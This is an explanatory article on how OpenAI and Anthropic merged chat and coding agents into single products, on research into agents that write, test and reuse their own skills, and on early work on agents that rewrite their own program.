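OpenAI first tried adding an agent to its chatbot. In 2025 it launched Operator, a ChatGPT tool that navigated websites for the user, and later turned it into ChatGPT agent. Few people used either. Thibault Sottiaux, who led the Codex team before taking charge of OpenAI's core product, calls those attempts "too early" in *Meet the OpenAI Engineer Leading ChatGPT’s Biggest Transformation Yet*. He says the models weren't reliable enough, so OpenAI had to restrict heavily what they could do. According to the profile, consumers also didn't know what to do with an agent, whereas software engineers had found plenty of uses.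 A better model fixes the reliability problem but doesn't obviously give consumers a use for agents. Sottiaux's answer is for ChatGPT to start with minor jobs, so that users gradually trust it with bigger ones.

The new plan started from the coding agent. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT with Codex-powered ‘workspace agents’ for teams* notes that The Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI would combine its Mac apps for ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas web browser into one "superapp". Sottiaux said the work was mostly to turn Codex into a general-purpose agent and then merge it into ChatGPT. The effort was not huge by the company's standards. His Codex team had about 40 people two months before the interview.

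Signs of the first step appeared in Codex. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI began adding plugins for sales, investment banking, product design and other jobs, according to *ChatGPT Business* (2026), its log of changes for business customers. These plugins are packages of skills and connections to other software. The same update added 66 smaller plugins, each for a single program, such as the customer database Salesforce. By then Codex was effectively an office agent, but office workers had to open an app made for programmers to use it.

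The second step came on 9 July, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that gathers information from a user's apps and files, produces spreadsheets, slides, documents and small web apps, and can work on a project for hours. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes it as having Codex technology built in. On the same day, the Codex app became the new ChatGPT desktop app. Developers who installed the usual Codex update got Chat and Work alongside their coding agent, while people with the old ChatGPT app had to download the new one. OpenAI renamed the old app ChatGPT Classic and kept it running.

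As part of the change, OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August and moved its functions into a browser inside the desktop app and a Chrome extension.

OpenAI has largely merged the engines behind Work and Codex. Both count usage in the same way, and they usually get new models together. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna reached both on 22 September, and GPT-6.1 Sol followed a week later. Chat has had its own selection of models, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), and got GPT-6 only in October.

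The app is less merged than its single icon suggests. A menu in the top left corner offers ChatGPT or Codex, and inside ChatGPT a second switch offers Chat or Work. Chat and Work share projects and a list of recent conversations. Codex has a separate view and a separate history, as OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app* explains. When OpenAI improved ChatGPT's memory for business customers in June, it left Codex's memory as it was. One link between them came in August with Computer History, an optional Mac feature that records what a user does in chosen apps and websites and makes that context available to both ChatGPT and Codex. (It logs events such as interactions with a program, and takes no screenshots.)

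OpenAI combined Chat and Work into a single conversation last, and so far only for some users. Mangalam (2026), in *OpenAI is merging Chat and Work into one ChatGPT experience*, reported on 2 November that OpenAI planned to let users go from a question to a long task without changing tabs, though they would still open Codex separately. The two modes already overlapped somewhat, because GPT-6 Pro in the Chat tab had been able to split a task among several agents working in parallel since mid-October. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 开始合并 ChatGPT 聊天 / 工作模式*, OpenAI began giving the combined mode to a small share of subscribers to its Pro plans on 26 November.

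On 29 September, OpenAI also introduced the "dot", an agent that stays on between conversations and has its own computer in the cloud. The user gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and decides what it can do without asking. Dots are part of ChatGPT, which fits the idea of one app, but users still have to choose between a dot and an ordinary conversation for each job.

### Anthropic: from Claude Code into Claude

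Anthropic started with Claude Code's harness, which it already offered to developers as the Claude Code SDK, a software development kit for building their own agents. In 2025 it renamed the kit the Claude Agent SDK because developers could use it for much more than coding. The new version kept the loop and the tools, which are roughly what coding and general-purpose agents share, but stopped loading Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions written for a programming assistant, by default.

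Anthropic released Cowork, a version for people who don't program, on 12 January 2026. It was a new tab in the Claude desktop app, next to Chat and Code, and was first available to subscribers to the expensive Max plan on Macs. Willison had been calling Claude Code a general agent disguised as a developer tool. He thought it mainly lacked an interface without a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and a name that wouldn't frighten other people away. Cowork supplied both. Anthropic's *Navigating the Claude desktop app* describes Cowork and Code as both "Claude Code underneath".

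At first the three tabs had little else in common. Age of Product's *Working with Cowork* warned users that each tab had its own sandbox, memory and instructions, even though the tabs looked like views of one product. A fact mentioned in one tab was not available in the others. Cowork and Code shared an engine, but Chat was a different system.

Anthropic then gradually removed the differences between Chat and Cowork. In July it extended Cowork to the web and phones, and put projects and finished documents from Chat and Cowork in one place. In August it turned the side panel of its Chrome extension into a Cowork session, so a task started in a browser tab could continue on a phone, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*.

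The shared memory followed on 25 August. Claude now writes what it learns during a conversation into short files sorted by topic, whereas earlier versions summarised conversations after they ended. Both Chat and Cowork can use these files, so a preference for euros mentioned once in a chat also applies when Cowork makes an expense sheet. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a team's definition of its metrics, which is explained once and used in every quarterly report afterwards.

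A shared memory also spreads mistakes. If Claude has saved the wrong currency, the error now appears in both chat and office work, though correcting one file fixes it in both. Users can read, edit and delete each file. Memory is on by default for individual subscribers and free users, while in organisations an administrator has to allow it and each member has to turn it on. Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health or religion unless the user chooses otherwise. It is never meant to save certain other information, such as government identity numbers and criminal history.

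On 16 September Anthropic began removing the choice between "Chat" and "Cowork" from Claude's message box. In the new version every conversation starts as a chat, and Claude automatically uses Cowork's abilities when a task needs files, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*. Anthropic has been rolling this out gradually to individual subscribers, and organisations get it if an administrator has switched it on. OpenAI began its own limited rollout about ten weeks later.

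Claude Code has stayed outside most of this. It still has its own tab, where each session has a separate history and project folder, according to Anthropic's guide to the tab. It isn't part of the shared memory either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*. The closest thing to a conversation that also covers coding is Dispatch, a single continuing thread that a user can reach from a phone. It passes each task to Claude Code or Cowork, as The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork breaks off the laptop and onto your phone* describes. The two are still separate products, but the user doesn't have to choose between them.

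Anthropic has also kept launching separately named products. Claude Duet opened on 21 October as a research preview, and Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describes it as a new app in which Claude works as a proactive agent. Dotson (2026), in *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals*, places it in the market for office work, which Cowork already serves. In late November, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Ship, which reviews and fixes proposed code changes, and then Claude projects, in which one conversation directs work in several parallel threads. The projects feature continues the move toward a single conversation, but Duet and Ship add two more names for people to learn.

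### Where the work runs

Deciding which computer does the work is probably a harder part of a merger than changing tabs and menus. Chatbots have always run on their company's servers, so they are available from any device. Coding agents started out on developers' own machines, which already had the project, the programming tools and the logins. A merged product has to offer both options, and what the agent can access depends on where it runs.

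Cowork first ran on the user's computer, in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one), and worked on folders the user had shared with it. When the laptop was closed, work stopped, and any scheduled report had to wait until somebody opened the app. In July, Anthropic added sessions that run on its own servers. These continue when the laptop is closed, and the user can follow them from a phone, but the user's folders aren't on those servers.

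Anthropic solves this with the desktop app. While the app is open and connected, a cloud session can use it to reach the user's machine. Most of the table comes from Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*.

| What the user needs | Session on the user's computer | Session in the cloud, desktop app open | Session in the cloud, desktop app closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files in the computer's folders | Yes | Yes, after the user attaches the folder | No |
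| Programs on the computer's screen | Yes | Yes | No |
| Connected online services, such as Google Drive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Work that continues with the laptop shut | No | Yes, but without the laptop's files and programs | Yes |
| Memory shared with chat | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the owner of the receipts uses a phone to ask for the expense sheet while their laptop is closed. If the receipts are in Google Drive, a cloud session can do the whole job. If they are in a folder on the laptop, the session can start, but it can't open them until the laptop is awake and the app is connected. Even then, Anthropic warns that very large files, or very many of them, may slow it down.

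A session also can't move from one place to the other once it has started. Moving it would be difficult because, by the middle of a job, an agent may have half-finished files, newly installed software and running programs that would all have to move with it. When a cloud session ends, Anthropic saves the files that Claude delivered to the user and discards other working files. The script that read the receipts would therefore be lost unless Claude delivered it along with the expense sheet.

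These limits shaped the merger. Sessions on the user's computer don't use the shared memory, and the new version of Claude with a single conversation runs tasks only in the cloud. The user no longer picks a mode, but can no longer choose to run the task locally either. For someone who works mostly in online services, that is a good trade. For someone whose work sits in folders on a laptop, it means keeping the desktop app open. (Running locally never meant that the contents of the files stayed on the laptop, because the model itself runs on servers and has to read them.)

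OpenAI has kept both cloud and local arrangements. Work conversations in the cloud sync across a user's devices, while local ones stay on the computer where they began. Codex Remote lets users control the coding agent from a phone, while the files, commands and the agent's local work remain on their own Mac or Windows machine. Codex Cloud, which OpenAI launched on 29 September, gives each task its own workspace on a server, so the task can continue while the user's computer is asleep.

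The cloud seems to suit coding better than much office work, even though coding agents began on the desktop. Developers usually keep a project in an online repository with a list of the software it needs, and a server can use these to rebuild the working environment. In Codex Cloud, a user sets up such an environment once and reuses it. An office worker's environment might be a folder of scans, two open spreadsheets and an expense portal that only works from the company network, with no written instructions for rebuilding it on another machine.

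### What the usage figures count

OpenAI has published several figures on Codex use that measure different things, so they don't form a single growth curve. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly active users, over six times as many as when the desktop app came out in February. About 20% of them were knowledge workers rather than developers, and that group was growing more than three times as fast. On 9 July, OpenAI again gave the total as more than 5 million a week and said over 1 million used Codex for work outside software development.

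The 20% and 1 million figures are consistent, but the first is based on users' occupations and the second on what they do with Codex. A programmer who has Codex draft a budget counts toward the second but not the first. By either measure, roughly one in five users was already using Codex as a general agent before OpenAI gave it a general name.

After the July launch, OpenAI began to count ChatGPT Work and Codex users together. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI launches small business program*, reported 10 million users of the two on 21 July. By 29 September there were more than 35 million a week, according to *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's developer conference. OpenAI had made a new agent available to people who already used ChatGPT, including those on the free plan if they had the desktop app, so the increase doesn't measure the growth of Codex alone.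 The combined figure also doesn't separate programmers from office workers, or people who hand over long projects from people who tried the new tab once that week.

Even so, 35 million is a lot of people for a kind of product that had failed to catch on a year earlier, though it is only about 3% of the 1.2 billion who were using ChatGPT each week. Most ChatGPT users were still just chatting, which may be partly why OpenAI wants to put the agent in the same conversation.

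More than 90% of Cowork use was not software development, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* in July, and The Next Web puts coding at 8.7% of sessions. Business operations and content creation together made up about half. Anthropic didn't give a number of users. The figures confirm that people do office work with an engine built for programming, but the percentage is high partly because Anthropic has a separate product for writing software, Claude Code, which is one tab away.

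### One tool or several

Sottiaux expects users of the superapp to ask for what they want in ordinary language without seeing whether the agent writes code, calls another program or browses the web to do it. He also expects people to teach each other what the agent can do, with the model acting almost as a mentor.

The desktop app of July 2026 had not reached that point. IT之家's *OpenAI将合并ChatGPT对话与工作台标签页，Codex仍保持独立* (2026), citing TechCrunch, called its layout confusing, with one choice between ChatGPT and Codex and another between Chat and Work. This is a good argument against merging the products only partway. When a company puts three products in one window, users have to learn how they differ, and somebody who wants a sales report from a database could reasonably try any of the three. Separate apps with clear purposes, or a single conversation, might have been easier to understand.

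Programmers have a better reason to want their own tool, because they are responsible for code that other people will run and need to inspect it before sharing it. Claude Code's tab shows a "diff", a comparison of each file before and after the agent's edit, and a terminal with the commands as they run. It works with git, a program that records every version of a project, so a developer can undo a bad change. The developer can also choose whether the agent proposes each edit, makes edits but asks before running commands, or writes a plan before changing anything. Most of these features would get in the way of someone using an agent to sort receipts.

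The two products also have different access to the machine. In Anthropic's desktop app, Cowork could work only in folders that the user had shared, while local sessions in the Code tab could access the file system and the developer's tools. Choosing a tab therefore set the agent's permissions as well as its appearance. If a conversation could move from a spreadsheet to a software project without the user switching tabs, the product would need another way to decide what the agent may access. Permissions seem a stronger reason to keep coding separate than the need for diffs, since a chat window could open a diff whenever code came up.

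The most visible complaints so far have been about money. An agent that works for an hour uses far more computing than a chat reply, and companies limit how much of it each subscription includes. Picking Chat or Work told users, at least roughly, which allowance they were using. From December, OpenAI counts ChatGPT and Codex use against a single allowance on its Plus, Pro and Business plans, even though Codex keeps a separate entrance, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI计划合并ChatGPT聊天与工作模式，Codex仍保持独立* (2026). Use is measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When the combined mode began to appear in November, some users objected that they would run out sooner. OpenAI replied that most people would not, though a few heavy users might. Quick replies from its Instant model don't count, so people who have used up their allowance can still chat.

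Hiding the code causes problems for office workers too. The agent that chose "American" vendors by looking for words in their names made its mistake in a script. A purchasing manager who saw only the finished order would probably not have noticed. Seeing the script would not have helped much, but a list of the rejected vendors with the reason for each might have. Anthropic's page on Cowork gives a similar example, in which Claude reconciles a folder of budget files and returns the spreadsheet with the differences flagged and a note on what it could not match. For someone who doesn't read code, such a note can partly replace a diff, provided the agent has noticed the problem.

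## Agents that write their own tools and skills

The script that reads the 60 receipts is normally lost when the session ends, so the agent has to write it again next month. If the agent instead saves the script where it will look in later sessions, with a note on when to use it, it has extended itself.

Agents could write their own tools and skills by 2023, and some products now do this routinely, but it is less clear whether it helps. In experiments, human-written skills improve agents' results a good deal. Skills that agents write in one go, before trying the task, have mostly made little difference or made results worse. Agents have done better when they could run a skill on practice tasks, see what failed and revise it.

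### From Minecraft to a folder of instructions

Voyager was a 2023 research agent that played the video game Minecraft. *SoK*, a survey of agent skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes how Voyager built up a library of programs. One part of the system proposed harder and harder tasks. When the agent succeeded at something new, its solution became a candidate for the library, and the agent could retrieve it later. For example, if it had saved programs for collecting wood and making planks, it could call both when it needed a wooden pickaxe and work out only the last steps.

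Minecraft is an easier setting for an agent to write its own skills because the agent can check its inventory to see whether it has a pickaxe, whereas an expense sheet has no similar indication that an amount was misread.

A saved program is only part of a skill. Jiang and colleagues define a skill as

$$S = (C, \pi, T, R),$$

where $C$ is the condition under which the skill applies, $\pi$ is the procedure to follow, $T$ is the condition for stopping, and $R$ is the interface, meaning the skill's name, what it takes in and what it returns. In a receipts skill, $C$ holds when somebody wants an expense sheet from a folder of receipts, and $\pi$ is the scripts and instructions. $T$ holds when every file has a row or appears on a list of unreadable files. A leftover script has only $\pi$. Without $C$, the agent might run it on a folder of bank statements, and without $T$ it might stop at 59 rows.

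Self-extension begins when an agent lacks a tool it needs. For example, an agent processing receipts may find that several are sideways photographs and that no installed tool can straighten them. The agent writes a script to do it and tests the script on three photographs. It then stores the script in a folder with instructions and a description such as "Straighten photographed receipts before reading them". In a later session, the harness gives the model a list of descriptions, the model picks the one that fits, and the agent loads the instructions and runs the script. Researchers have seen agents fail at nearly all of these steps.

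Many agents now use the same format for skills, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025. Each skill is a folder that must contain a SKILL.md file, which starts with a name and a description and continues with instructions. Scripts, templates and reference documents are optional. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, counted about 2 million skills in public collections, without removing duplicates between collections. Of the 767,430 they could download, 59.9% consisted of a single file, which means they had instructions but no separate scripts.

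After reading a skill's instructions, an agent opens its other files only if it needs them. This saves space, but it might also affect how well the agent works. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SkillJuror* on 82 tasks, presenting the same knowledge either as one long file or as a short file that points to others. With the second arrangement, agents used 3.85 of a skill's files per attempt, up from 1.18, and passed 17 more of 410 attempts, a gain of about 4 percentage points. The arrangement helped less on tasks that depended on an exact output format or a numerical threshold, perhaps because an agent can miss such details when they are in a separate file.

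### Agents that save skills as they work

Hermes Agent is an open-source agent from Nous Research that runs in a terminal, a desktop app or a messaging app. According to Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*, it learns from experience by saving procedures as skills for future sessions, and it revises those skills while using them. CodeCut's *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills* describes a component called the Curator, which tracks how often the agent uses each skill, archives stale ones and suggests which to combine. Frequency of use is a rough guide to quality, though, because an agent can use a faulty skill every day. A good skill can also look stale because its task is infrequent, such as preparing an annual tax return.

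OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, handles new skills more cautiously. Its Skill Workshop feature saves the agent's draft in a file called PROPOSAL.md, which the agent doesn't load as a skill. The draft becomes a live SKILL.md only when someone applies it, and OpenClaw keeps the information needed to undo the change, according to OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*. OpenClaw explains, sensibly, that a user can ignore one bad answer, but a bad skill can affect all later work of that kind. A person who reads the draft might notice that it contains last month's exchange rate, but they would probably need a test to discover that the script fails on rotated photographs.

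Agents also don't always use the tools they save. For *Can coding agents self-improve?* (2025), Alessio asked GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to build whatever tools they thought would make them better programmers. GPT-5 built more than a dozen small utilities. Each model then had to rebuild a podcasting app, which would have taken Alessio four or five hours. Both finished with only a little help, but neither used the tools it had made. Alessio then had them build better tools based on what had gone wrong, reset the project, and gave them the same job. GPT-5 ignored its tools again, even though the program that passes messages between parts of the app wasn't running, a problem it had just built a tool for. It said that fixing the problem directly had been faster.

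These models are out of date, and a single job they could nearly do without tools is a poor test of tools. In early 2026, a developer at the networking company ngrok ran a longer trial with a home-made coding agent called bmo, which was instructed to build a new tool immediately whenever something went wrong. Over nearly 100 sessions it built 11 tools and 7 skills, but almost never in the middle of a job. It put the work off until the maintenance session held every ten sessions. When the developer asked why, bmo answered that the maintenance session was a safe place to put such tasks, though a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence.

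bmo had a skill for recording the user's corrections and preferences, but used it just twice in more than 60 sessions. The model had to detect when the skill applied while working on something else, and the developer later found that the skill's description also had too little detail. Another skill, a list of three questions to answer at the end of each session, worked every time because it was always used at the same point. Some of bmo's tools helped. In the first week, bmo tried to start a test web server with ordinary commands and couldn't shut it down, so the developer had to stop it by hand. Its later tool for the job succeeded 80% of the time.

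### What good skills can add

Li and colleagues built SkillsBench to measure how much skills help. It has 87 tasks in eight fields, each checked by a fixed program. They ran 18 pairings of a model and a harness on every task three times without skills and three times with human-written skills. With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every pairing improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points.

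A skill could easily give away the answer, so the rules required each one to cover a class of problems rather than a particular task. One task asks the agent to use US government data to find river stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents improvised their statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. The pass rate rose to 68.5% with the human-written skill, which named the method US hydrologists use, the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, and gave the function calls for it.

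Skills helped most in natural science, by 28.8 points, and much less in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7), which models have seen more of in training. The five tasks with the longest skill documentation gained only 0.7 points on average, compared with 21.5 for tasks with skills of ordinary length. Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, often by leading the agent to use a more elaborate method than the task needed.

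The average gain probably overstates the benefit of a typical downloaded skill, because Li and colleagues took their skills from the top quarter by quality. Those skills had a mean score of 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general.

### When the agent writes the skill first

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could write the skills themselves, without human authors. A first session read the task and wrote skills for it using skill-creator, Anthropic's skill for writing skills, under instructions not to solve the task. A second session, with an empty history, then attempted the task with only those skills. All three pairings tested this way scored lower than they did with no skills.

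| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The losses range from 8.1 to 11.5 points. To find out why, the researchers read the records of a few runs, chosen because the scores differed sharply. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the second session never opened or mentioned the skills. In Claude Code, where both sessions shared one sandbox, writing the skill could use up the attempt. On one task, the first session produced a correct 3D file as an experiment but left it in a temporary folder because it had been instructed not to solve the task. That session was still writing the skill when the record ended.

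Sometimes the agent did use the skill, but the skill was wrong. In one task, the agent had to find the mass of an object from a 3D scan. In the first session, it guessed that the scan was in millimetres, then wrote a skill that stated this as fact and included a script to convert the units. In both runs with that skill, the agent used the script without question and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The human-written skill included a warning against this assumption. Ten days later the benchmark's maintainers changed the verifier to accept the millimetre reading too, so the guess was more reasonable than its score suggests.

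In the clearest success, the first session had explored the sandbox where the task was set, and its skill listed the exact parts of a web page that needed fixing. This was not really a success for reuse, because the skill was effectively an answer key for that page and would be no use on another.

The audit doesn't explain all of the loss, because an agent that ignores a skill should do about as well as an agent without one, not 11 points worse. A few runs with self-written skills are missing, and if they count as failures, they could account for about 1 point of the loss with Codex and 3 with Gemini CLI. The rest might come from something in the set-up that the audit didn't catch.

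Other measurements put the effect closer to zero. According to Jiang and colleagues, the first version of SkillsBench reported that self-written skills lowered pass rates by only 1.3 points, while human-written ones raised them by 16.2. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) then made a much larger comparison on investment tasks such as building a portfolio or estimating losses in a market crash. On a scale from 0 to 1, and excluding one model that failed everything, the mean score was 0.366 without skills, 0.371 with self-written skills and 0.528 with human-written ones.

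The agents loaded the skills they had written in 97.7% of attempts, so lack of use doesn't explain why the skills failed here. The agents had no source of new information. They wrote down what they already believed about portfolio construction and read it back, which added no knowledge and used up some of the 12 turns allowed per attempt. The median attempt used about 40,000 tokens, twice as many as without skills.

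The human-written skills in this benchmark had an unfair advantage because they included working programs for the hard calculations, which the other agents lacked. With these skills, the mean score on the simplest portfolio problems rose from 0.247 to 0.719. These problems require an agent to pass a table of 900 numbers to an optimiser. A model that copies out the table itself tends to round the last digits, which changes the answer, but the human-written skill had a script that took the numbers directly from the source. Skills made no difference when the task was extracting figures from company filings, which needs little calculation. Much of the gain may therefore come from the programs rather than the written advice, and Bek and colleagues say their design can't separate the two.

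They repeated part of the experiment in Hermes Agent, where human-written skills raised the mean score from 0.354 to 0.679. But they turned off the agent's memory and its own skills and tested only the skills they supplied, so the result doesn't show how well Hermes Agent teaches itself.

### Finding the right skill

An agent that keeps saving skills will eventually have to search for them. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gathered 34,198 public skills and tested agents on 84 SkillsBench tasks under steadily less convenient conditions. The paper argues that the benchmark's own skills fit its tasks too closely. For a flood task like the one above, three skills supplied the data source, the address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the flood days, nearly a complete solution.

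The table shows their results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| What the agent had | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| The task's own skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4% |
| The task's own skills, to load or ignore | 51.2% |
| The same skills mixed with irrelevant ones, five or so in total | 43.5% |
| Five skills it found by searching a collection that included the task's own | 40.1% |
| Five skills it found by searching a collection without the task's own | 38.4% |
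| No skills | 35.4% |

Claude loaded all of a task's own skills in 49% of attempts when no others were available, but in only 31% when a few irrelevant skills were added. In the last search condition, it loaded any skill in only 16% of attempts. Two weaker models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse with those search results than with no skills. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may choose better. The same problem applies to an agent's own library. If an agent has saved four slightly different receipt scripts, it has to pick the one that works.

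Liu and colleagues found one remedy. The agent first attempts the task, then judges which of its search results were useful, without access to the verifier. It combines the useful parts into a new skill and starts the task again. This raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2% when the right skills were somewhere in the collection. When they weren't, the rate went from 38.4% to 37.9%. Rewriting can make better use of what the skills already contain, but it didn't supply missing knowledge. The agent also in effect gets a practice run at the same task, so the method takes more computation than a search.

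### Improving a skill by testing it

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), from the National University of Singapore and City University of Hong Kong, gives the agent a way to find out that a skill is wrong, which it lacked in the earlier experiments. The method starts with a nearly empty skill. A meta agent, whose job is to improve the skill, runs an ordinary agent with it on training tasks and reads the records and test results to see what went wrong. The meta agent then writes one or two revised versions, called candidates. For each, it must state what it observed, what it expects the change to do, and what result would prove that expectation wrong.

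The system then runs the candidates on tasks with a verifier. A separate reviewer, which can't see the meta agent's reasoning, rejects any candidate that makes no substantial change or that the agent never loads. Such a candidate could otherwise win by luck. The meta agent then either picks a version to continue from or stops. It can write at most four candidates for each skill.

One task was to export the parts of a 3D scene as separate files. With the nearly empty skill, the agent failed every test. In one training run, all 60 individual parts were right, but a file that combined several of them had its pieces in the wrong positions. The meta agent worked out from the record of that run that the script had ignored each group's position in the whole scene. It added a corrected export script and a rule about coordinates that an agent would have no reason to think of from the task description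 alone. With the new skill, the agent passed all five test runs.

The instructions for all this are themselves a skill, which Tao and colleagues call the meta-skill, and the meta agent can revise it by the same method. To score a version $m$ of the meta-skill, the system uses it to improve a skill on a practice problem $q$ and measures the gain:

$$g(m,q) = S(s^{*}_{q}(m)) - S(s^{0}_{q}).$$

Here $s^{0}_{q}$ is the starting skill, $s^{*}_{q}(m)$ is the skill the meta agent ends up with, and $S$ is the average test score. If a skill's score rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the meta-skill gets a score of 0.5 for that problem. Its overall score is the average over several problems.

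The meta agent had accepted a revised skill that scored no better than the old one and still had the fault it was supposed to fix. It identified its original instructions on ties as too lenient and wrote a stricter rule, which accepts a tied candidate only if the record shows progress on that fault. The meta-skill's score rose from 0.55 to 0.83. When the team later used the new version on the benchmark, it selected 54% of tied candidates, compared with 83% for the original.

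This changes the procedure that makes improvements but leaves the model and the harness untouched. It is a short demonstration of recursion, though. The score rose once, the next version tied, and the process ended after two more attempts.

Tao and colleagues tested the resulting skills on 83 SkillsBench tasks, using Codex with GPT-6 Luna throughout.

| Source of the skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|
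| None | 45.5% |
| The agent, just before the task | 42.9% |
| Anthropic's skill-creator | 48.0% |
| SkillEvolver, an earlier system with a fixed procedure | 54.5% |
| Skill∞ with the original meta-skill | 55.9% |
| People | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ with the improved meta-skill | 60.7% |

Repeated testing produced 10.4 points of the 15.2-point gain over no skills, before the meta-skill had changed. The improved meta-skill added the other 4.8 points. Skill∞ also beat human-written skills with an older model (66.5% to 61.2%) and with a different harness (56.9% to 53.3%).

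Most of Skill∞'s lead over human-written skills comes from the five mathematics tasks, where it scored 92% compared with 40%. On the other 78 tasks, it led by only a little over 1 point. Human-written skills did better in cybersecurity, finance and natural science, where a task is more likely to depend on a professional convention that the agent can't discover by trial and error.

Skill∞'s meta agent could also read the training tasks' tests and reference solutions, which the human skill writers could not. Tao and colleagues don't specify how much those tasks differ from the ones in the final test. If the training tasks are close variants, part of the result comes from practice on nearly the same problems, while the human skill writers had to write for a whole class of problems. The result would be more convincing if the skills also worked on tasks that somebody else wrote afterwards.

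Still, the comparison explains fairly well why writing a skill in one go fails. The first draft contains what the model already believes, some of which is wrong, and there is no way to identify the wrong parts without test results. In Skill∞, tests cover the description as well as the instructions, because the agent has to find and load the skill unprompted, and a skill it overlooks fails review.

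Improving a skill with this feedback is expensive. It took 8.7 million input tokens per skill on average, though 94% of them were cached, meaning that the provider had already processed the same text and usually charges less for it. Improving the meta-skill took another 98 million, or 1.2 million for each of the 83 skills. Preparing the tests may be the larger burden, because someone has to supply practice tasks and a verifier that can mark them. For the receipts, the user could provide three old folders with the expense sheets that the accounts department accepted, but there may be no equivalent for a strategy memo.

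### When a saved tool pays for itself

Even a tool that works can use more tokens than it saves. Suppose an agent uses 30,000 tokens to write and save a receipt script. It then saves 4,000 tokens each time the script works, compared with starting afresh, and wastes 6,000 each time the script fails and it has to notice the problem and do the job another way. These numbers are invented but realistic in size. In Bek and colleagues' experiment, writing skills added about 20,000 tokens to the median attempt, and human-written skills reduced the average attempt by about 3,400 tokens.

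If the script works in a share $p$ of uses, the average saving per use is $4{,}000p - 6{,}000(1-p)$, and the number of uses needed to recover the cost is

$$n = \frac{30{,}000}{4{,}000p - 6{,}000(1-p)}.$$

| Share of uses that work | Average saving per use | Uses to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3,000 tokens | 10 |
| 80% | 2,000 tokens | 15 |
| 70% | 1,000 tokens | 30 |
| 60% | 0 | Never |

At 60% reliability, the script works more often than not but never saves enough tokens to make up for those spent writing it. Testing can therefore be worth a lot. Say the agent spends another 30,000 tokens on tests and this raises reliability from 70% to 90%. The script now takes twice as many tokens to produce but breaks even after 20 uses instead of 30.

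The formula counts only the occasions when the agent uses the script. If the agent overlooks the script half the time, it takes 20 folders of receipts to reach 10 uses. The formula also assumes that the agent notices every failure. If the script misreads an amount, the agent doesn't notice, and the expense sheet goes to the accounts department, correcting the error takes someone an afternoon instead of 6,000 tokens.

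By the same arithmetic, a skill that took 8.8 million tokens to develop would need more than 2,900 uses to break even if each use saved 3,000 tokens, or fewer if cached tokens are cheap. Saving tokens is the wrong reason to develop a skill that way. It makes more sense when the agent would otherwise fail, as with the 3D scene, or when many people can share the result. Even the simple script would take ten months to break even for a person with one business trip a month, and the expense form may have changed by then.

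## Agents that rewrite their own program

When an agent saves a receipt script as a skill, the harness that loads the script doesn't change. But a harness is ordinary code, so a coding agent can also edit its own harness. Each edit affects all the agent's later work, including its next edit, so anyone who builds such a system has to decide which edits to keep.

### From proof to testing

The strictest answer came first. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. The machine starts with two pieces of software. One works on its tasks by any ordinary method. The other searches for pairs, each made up of some rewriting code and a proof about that code. The machine's utility $u$ is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life,

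$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right],$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, $t$ is the present and $T$ is the end of the machine's life. It carries out a rewrite once it has proved that

$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{leave the program as it is}).$$

If the machine leaves its program as it is, it keeps searching for rewrites. When a much better rewrite is likely to turn up later and the current one would get in its way, leaving the program alone has the higher value, so no proof exists that the current rewrite is better. Schmidhuber shows that any rewrite the machine makes is therefore the best one open to it, given its assumptions and resources, and that it can't get stuck at a small improvement.

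To write such proofs, the machine needs axioms that describe its hardware, its starting program, its rewards and how its surroundings behave. Some proofs might be easy, such as a proof that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the time the edit takes. But the task looks hopeless for an agent that reads receipts, because somebody would have to state formally which receipts people will photograph, and the machine would have to prove what a language model with billions of weights will do with them. Even a change that sounds harmless can backfire. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a testing tool that works well in one set-up and confuses the agent in others.

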